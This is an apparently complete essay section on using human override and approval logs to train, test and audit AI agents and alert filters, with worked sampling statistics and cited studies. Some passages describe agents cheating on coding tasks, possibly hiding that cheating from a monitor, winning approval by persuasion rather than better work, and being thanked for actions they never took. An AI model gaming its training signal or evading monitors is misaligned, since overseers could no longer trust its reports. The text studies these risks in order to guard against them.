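A measure stops being independent evidence once a model is trained to improve it, an instance of Goodhart's law. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide what the monitor is meant to detect. Mitchell and colleagues accept training on people's preferences only if somebody audits the approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. An organisation has to reserve that independent evidence before training starts.

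A company might exclude the sessions of a randomly chosen tenth of its users from training. Excluding individual requests instead would be less safe, because requests from the same project can be so similar that training on one reveals the answer to another. After each release, experts judge a sample of the excluded sessions. If approval rises across the product but the experts find as many errors as before, the agent has probably only become more persuasive.

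If the company uses scores on the reserved sessions to pick the best of 20 versions, it also shouldn't report the winner's score on those sessions. Some of that score will be luck, and the company would need a fresh sample to measure how much.

Planted errors should never go into training. In Anthropic's test, 910 testers approved a dangerous command the software had inserted. If those entries had gone into training as ordinary approvals, the model would have had 910 examples of a dangerous command being rewarded. Relabelling the commands as dangerous would fix that problem, but training on the reviewers' responses would still teach the model which errors people notice and which they miss.

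Developers can still use a monitor in training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team that develops the Qwen language models combined a filter for badly designed tasks with monitoring of the agent's behaviour. The share of coding tasks that the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. A fall like this could also occur because the agent got better at hiding its cheating, so developers need another check that wasn't used in training to rule that out.

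### Fix faults and build tests first

Finding faults is the safest use of an override log, because a person looks for the cause before anything changes. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert at the Mayo Clinic, excluding drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts. Just 11 kinds produced nearly half of the overrides.

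An expert panel discussed the worst alerts. Users had overridden 99% of the 303,166 alerts about unverified medication lists, which appeared if a physician opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Changing when the alert appears might fix that. Four of the eight alerts with consistently high numbers of overrides existed for regulatory reasons, which a model could not learn from the overrides.

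Overrides of another alert, about infection precautions, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. The clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time, and interviews with staff identified this as one of the causes. A dismissal filter would have learned only that people had started ignoring the alert.

A fix has failed if the overrides fall but the original problem remains, for instance if medication lists go unverified as often as before.

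Some faults can become test cases. When a programmer stops the coding agent from deleting shared branches, the company can save a copy of the project, the programmer's request and the result the programmer wanted. Each new version of the agent gets the same request and passes if it doesn't delete the shared branches. The company should also add cases in which the programmer did want the shared branches deleted, because otherwise an agent that never deletes anything would pass every test.

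A mistaken override does less damage in a test than in training, because somebody can delete a bad test. Some of the tests will be bad. When the Qwen Team turned real code changes into tasks, it found some tests that were unrelated to the request and others that required the agent to reproduce a typing error. If pass rates climb while experts find as many errors in real work as before, the tests probably cover too little or the agent has learned to pass them without doing better work. The company should keep these tests out of training too.

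### Get independent labels at a bearable cost

An adjudicated label is a judgement of whether an output was right, made independently of the reviewer's response. If each judgement takes ten minutes, experts would need about 1,700 hours to label 10,000 actions, but only 100 hours to label a sample of 600.

As in an audit of drug alerts, the sample covers both overridden and accepted outputs. Each one gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. For Agent B, the company might sample as follows:

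| | Overridden | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the log | 300 | 9,700 |
| Actions that experts judge | 200 | 400 |
| Chance of selection | 67% | 4.1% |
| Weight of each action | 1.5 | 24.25 |
| Wrong actions found | 181 | 71 |
| Estimated wrong actions in the log | 272 | 1,722 |

The estimated error rate is 19.9%, with a 95% range of roughly 16% to 24%. Training should normally use the same weights, because errors make up 42% of the unweighted sample (252 of 600), about twice their real share.

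The company can manage with even fewer labels by sampling risky actions more heavily. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) applies this idea to administrative texts about research funding. Three language models read each text, and the researchers sorted the texts into six groups by how the models voted. People then labelled a sample from every group, including all the texts about the largest grants. A company could likewise have experts judge every approved command that deletes shared data, each with a weight of 1, and only a small share of the commands that just list files.

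A poor risk score wastes some effort but doesn't bias the estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which groups outputs by a model's confidence, explains that its estimates are valid because outputs are sampled randomly within each group and then weighted. But every output needs some chance of being selected, because weighting can't account for outputs that could never be sampled.

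The number of labels saved varies a lot. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tests a method that divides outputs into groups and samples likely errors more often within each group. On images of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels gave roughly the precision of 900 chosen at random. On credit data, 500 labels were equivalent to about 700 chosen at random. Favouring likely errors without first dividing the outputs into groups sometimes did worse than random sampling, because the score used to identify likely errors favoured the wrong cases.

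If experts often disagree with each other, or if two or three heavily weighted cases determine the result, the labels aren't ready for training. The company should clarify the criteria or label more cases from the heavily weighted group.

Training on correctly labelled examples can still make a model worse at some tasks. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models served simulated customers by day and were trained each night on conversations that had truly succeeded. About three-quarters of these concerned airlines, where the models succeeded more often. The larger model's score on airline tasks rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telecoms tasks, which were never part of its practice, fell from 32% to 10%. Although the study had only three runs and small tests, a company should check that its training examples cover the work it wants done, including the kinds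 its agent usually gets wrong.

### Show some hidden warnings at random

To learn about the warnings that a filter hides, a hospital can display a random few of them anyway.

Suppose a filter would hide 10,000 warnings and the hospital shows 500 of them at random. Each warning has a 5% chance of being shown, so each one shown represents 20. If independent experts find that ten of the 500 were valid, about 200 of the 10,000 were valid, with a 95% range of roughly 100 to 370. If they find none, the true number could still be as high as about 60.

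Experts could judge 500 hidden warnings without displaying them, but showing them to doctors also reveals how doctors respond. If doctors heed four of the ten valid ones, the filter would stop about 80 warnings that would have changed a prescription, although this estimate is very rough because it rests on only ten warnings. The hospital can use some of the 500 to retrain the filter to detect when a doctor has become more attentive, but it should keep the rest out of training. If it reserved only half and found five valid warnings among those 250, the estimated range for valid warnings stopped would widen to about 65 to 460.

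Payment companies face the same problem when they block suspected fraud. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's talk about the payment company Stripe, describes letting through a random 5% of the payments Stripe's model would block. In one made-up example, the model flags 100,000 payments out of a million. Of the 5,000 that go through, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies 80,000 frauds among all those flagged. Another 10,000 frauds have scores too low to flag, so the model catches about 89% of all fraud. When Stripe trains the next model, it gives each payment let through this way a weight of 20.

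Manapat suggests varying the chance that a payment is let through, so that more of the borderline payments go through and hardly any of the obvious frauds. The log must then record each payment's chance. A hospital could do the same by showing more of the warnings that its filter only just hides. However, a single case that was unlikely to be shown can then greatly change the estimate. If the filter's most confident dismissals have a 1% chance of being shown, each valid one that is shown adds 100 to the estimated number of valid warnings.

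The hospital has to accept about 490 useless interruptions. If the share of valid warnings among those shown at random rises, that is a reason to loosen the filter or switch it off.

### The case for using raw responses

All of this is slow and expensive. If a better agent would prevent errors, every month spent adjudicating labels leaves users with the worse one. At Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, an expert verdict that took a week would apply to a version more than 30 releases old. Jackson and colleagues also point out that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. Real users make requests that nobody thought to test.

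User reactions can also be an easy way to screen new versions. Han and colleagues found that their prediction model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in actual Love reactions across ten versions of Meta's chatbot. This shows only that the company can predict reactions. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users keep using the chatbot, can be much harder to model.

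The Qwen Team has stronger evidence that feedback can improve the work itself. They collected 125,528 records of senior software engineers using a coding assistant and had a language model judge from each reply whether the engineer was satisfied. Training the assistant towards the work that engineers praised and away from the work they criticised raised its score on an internal coding benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%, compared with ordinary training that did not use these judgements. Giving the criticised work no weight lowered the average score on three other benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, apparently because failed attempts still contained useful material.

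But these ratings were much better than a permission log. The engineers were commenting on work they needed. The language model marked unclear replies as neutral instead of counting silence as approval, and it classed 76.6% of replies as neutral and 3.5% as positive. It also recorded whether criticism was fair.

Results with ordinary users are less encouraging. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on feedback from public chat logs. Using the content of the feedback, as well as whether users were pleased, helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

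Kongsilp's simulations suggest why. In the customer-service task, the customers couldn't see the database that showed whether the agent had done what they asked. One thanked the agent for cancelling flights it hadn't cancelled. When Kongsilp trained the models on conversations that seemed to have satisfied the customer, 80% of those conversations were failures, and the larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 4%. (Training on true successes also lowered it, to 13%.)

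In a shopping task where users could see whether the purchase was right, four of five models performed nearly as well for two weeks as models trained on true outcomes. Their performance then declined for unclear reasons. The fifth model's performance dropped sharply after its first night, when it learned from one failed purchase to which the user had responded politely. These were very small models with simulated users. A large model that learns from millions of responses wouldn't be so sensitive to one mistake, but it would still learn from mistakes that most users share.

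Raw responses are good enough to train on when errors are visible, minor and reversible, and the reviewers are paying attention. Cursor's Tab suggestions come close to meeting these conditions, since an attentive programmer loses about a second to a wrong variable name. Programmers will accept some bad suggestions, and the model will be rewarded for them, but the programmer can undo them and the company can retrain the model. Requests for permission to delete shared branches fail at least two of the conditions, because the loss may be permanent and tired programmers approve commands without reading them.

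### Choosing a use

| What the organisation knows | Use of the log | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the responses is unclear, or h and f are unknown | Find faults for people to fix | Overrides fall but the original problem remains |
| Someone can recreate the case and define the right result | Build test cases | Pass rates rise but experts find as many errors in real work |
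| Errors are hidden, costly or permanent, and experts can judge them | Train on adjudicated labels, with weights | Experts disagree, or errors rise in the reserved sessions |
| Errors are visible, cheap and reversible, and reviewers catch most planted errors | Train on raw responses | Approval rises but errors in the reserved sessions don't fall |
| h is close to f, and no independent labels are available | Don't train | – |
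| A filter hides some outputs | Show a random share, whatever the other uses | The share of valid warnings among them rises |
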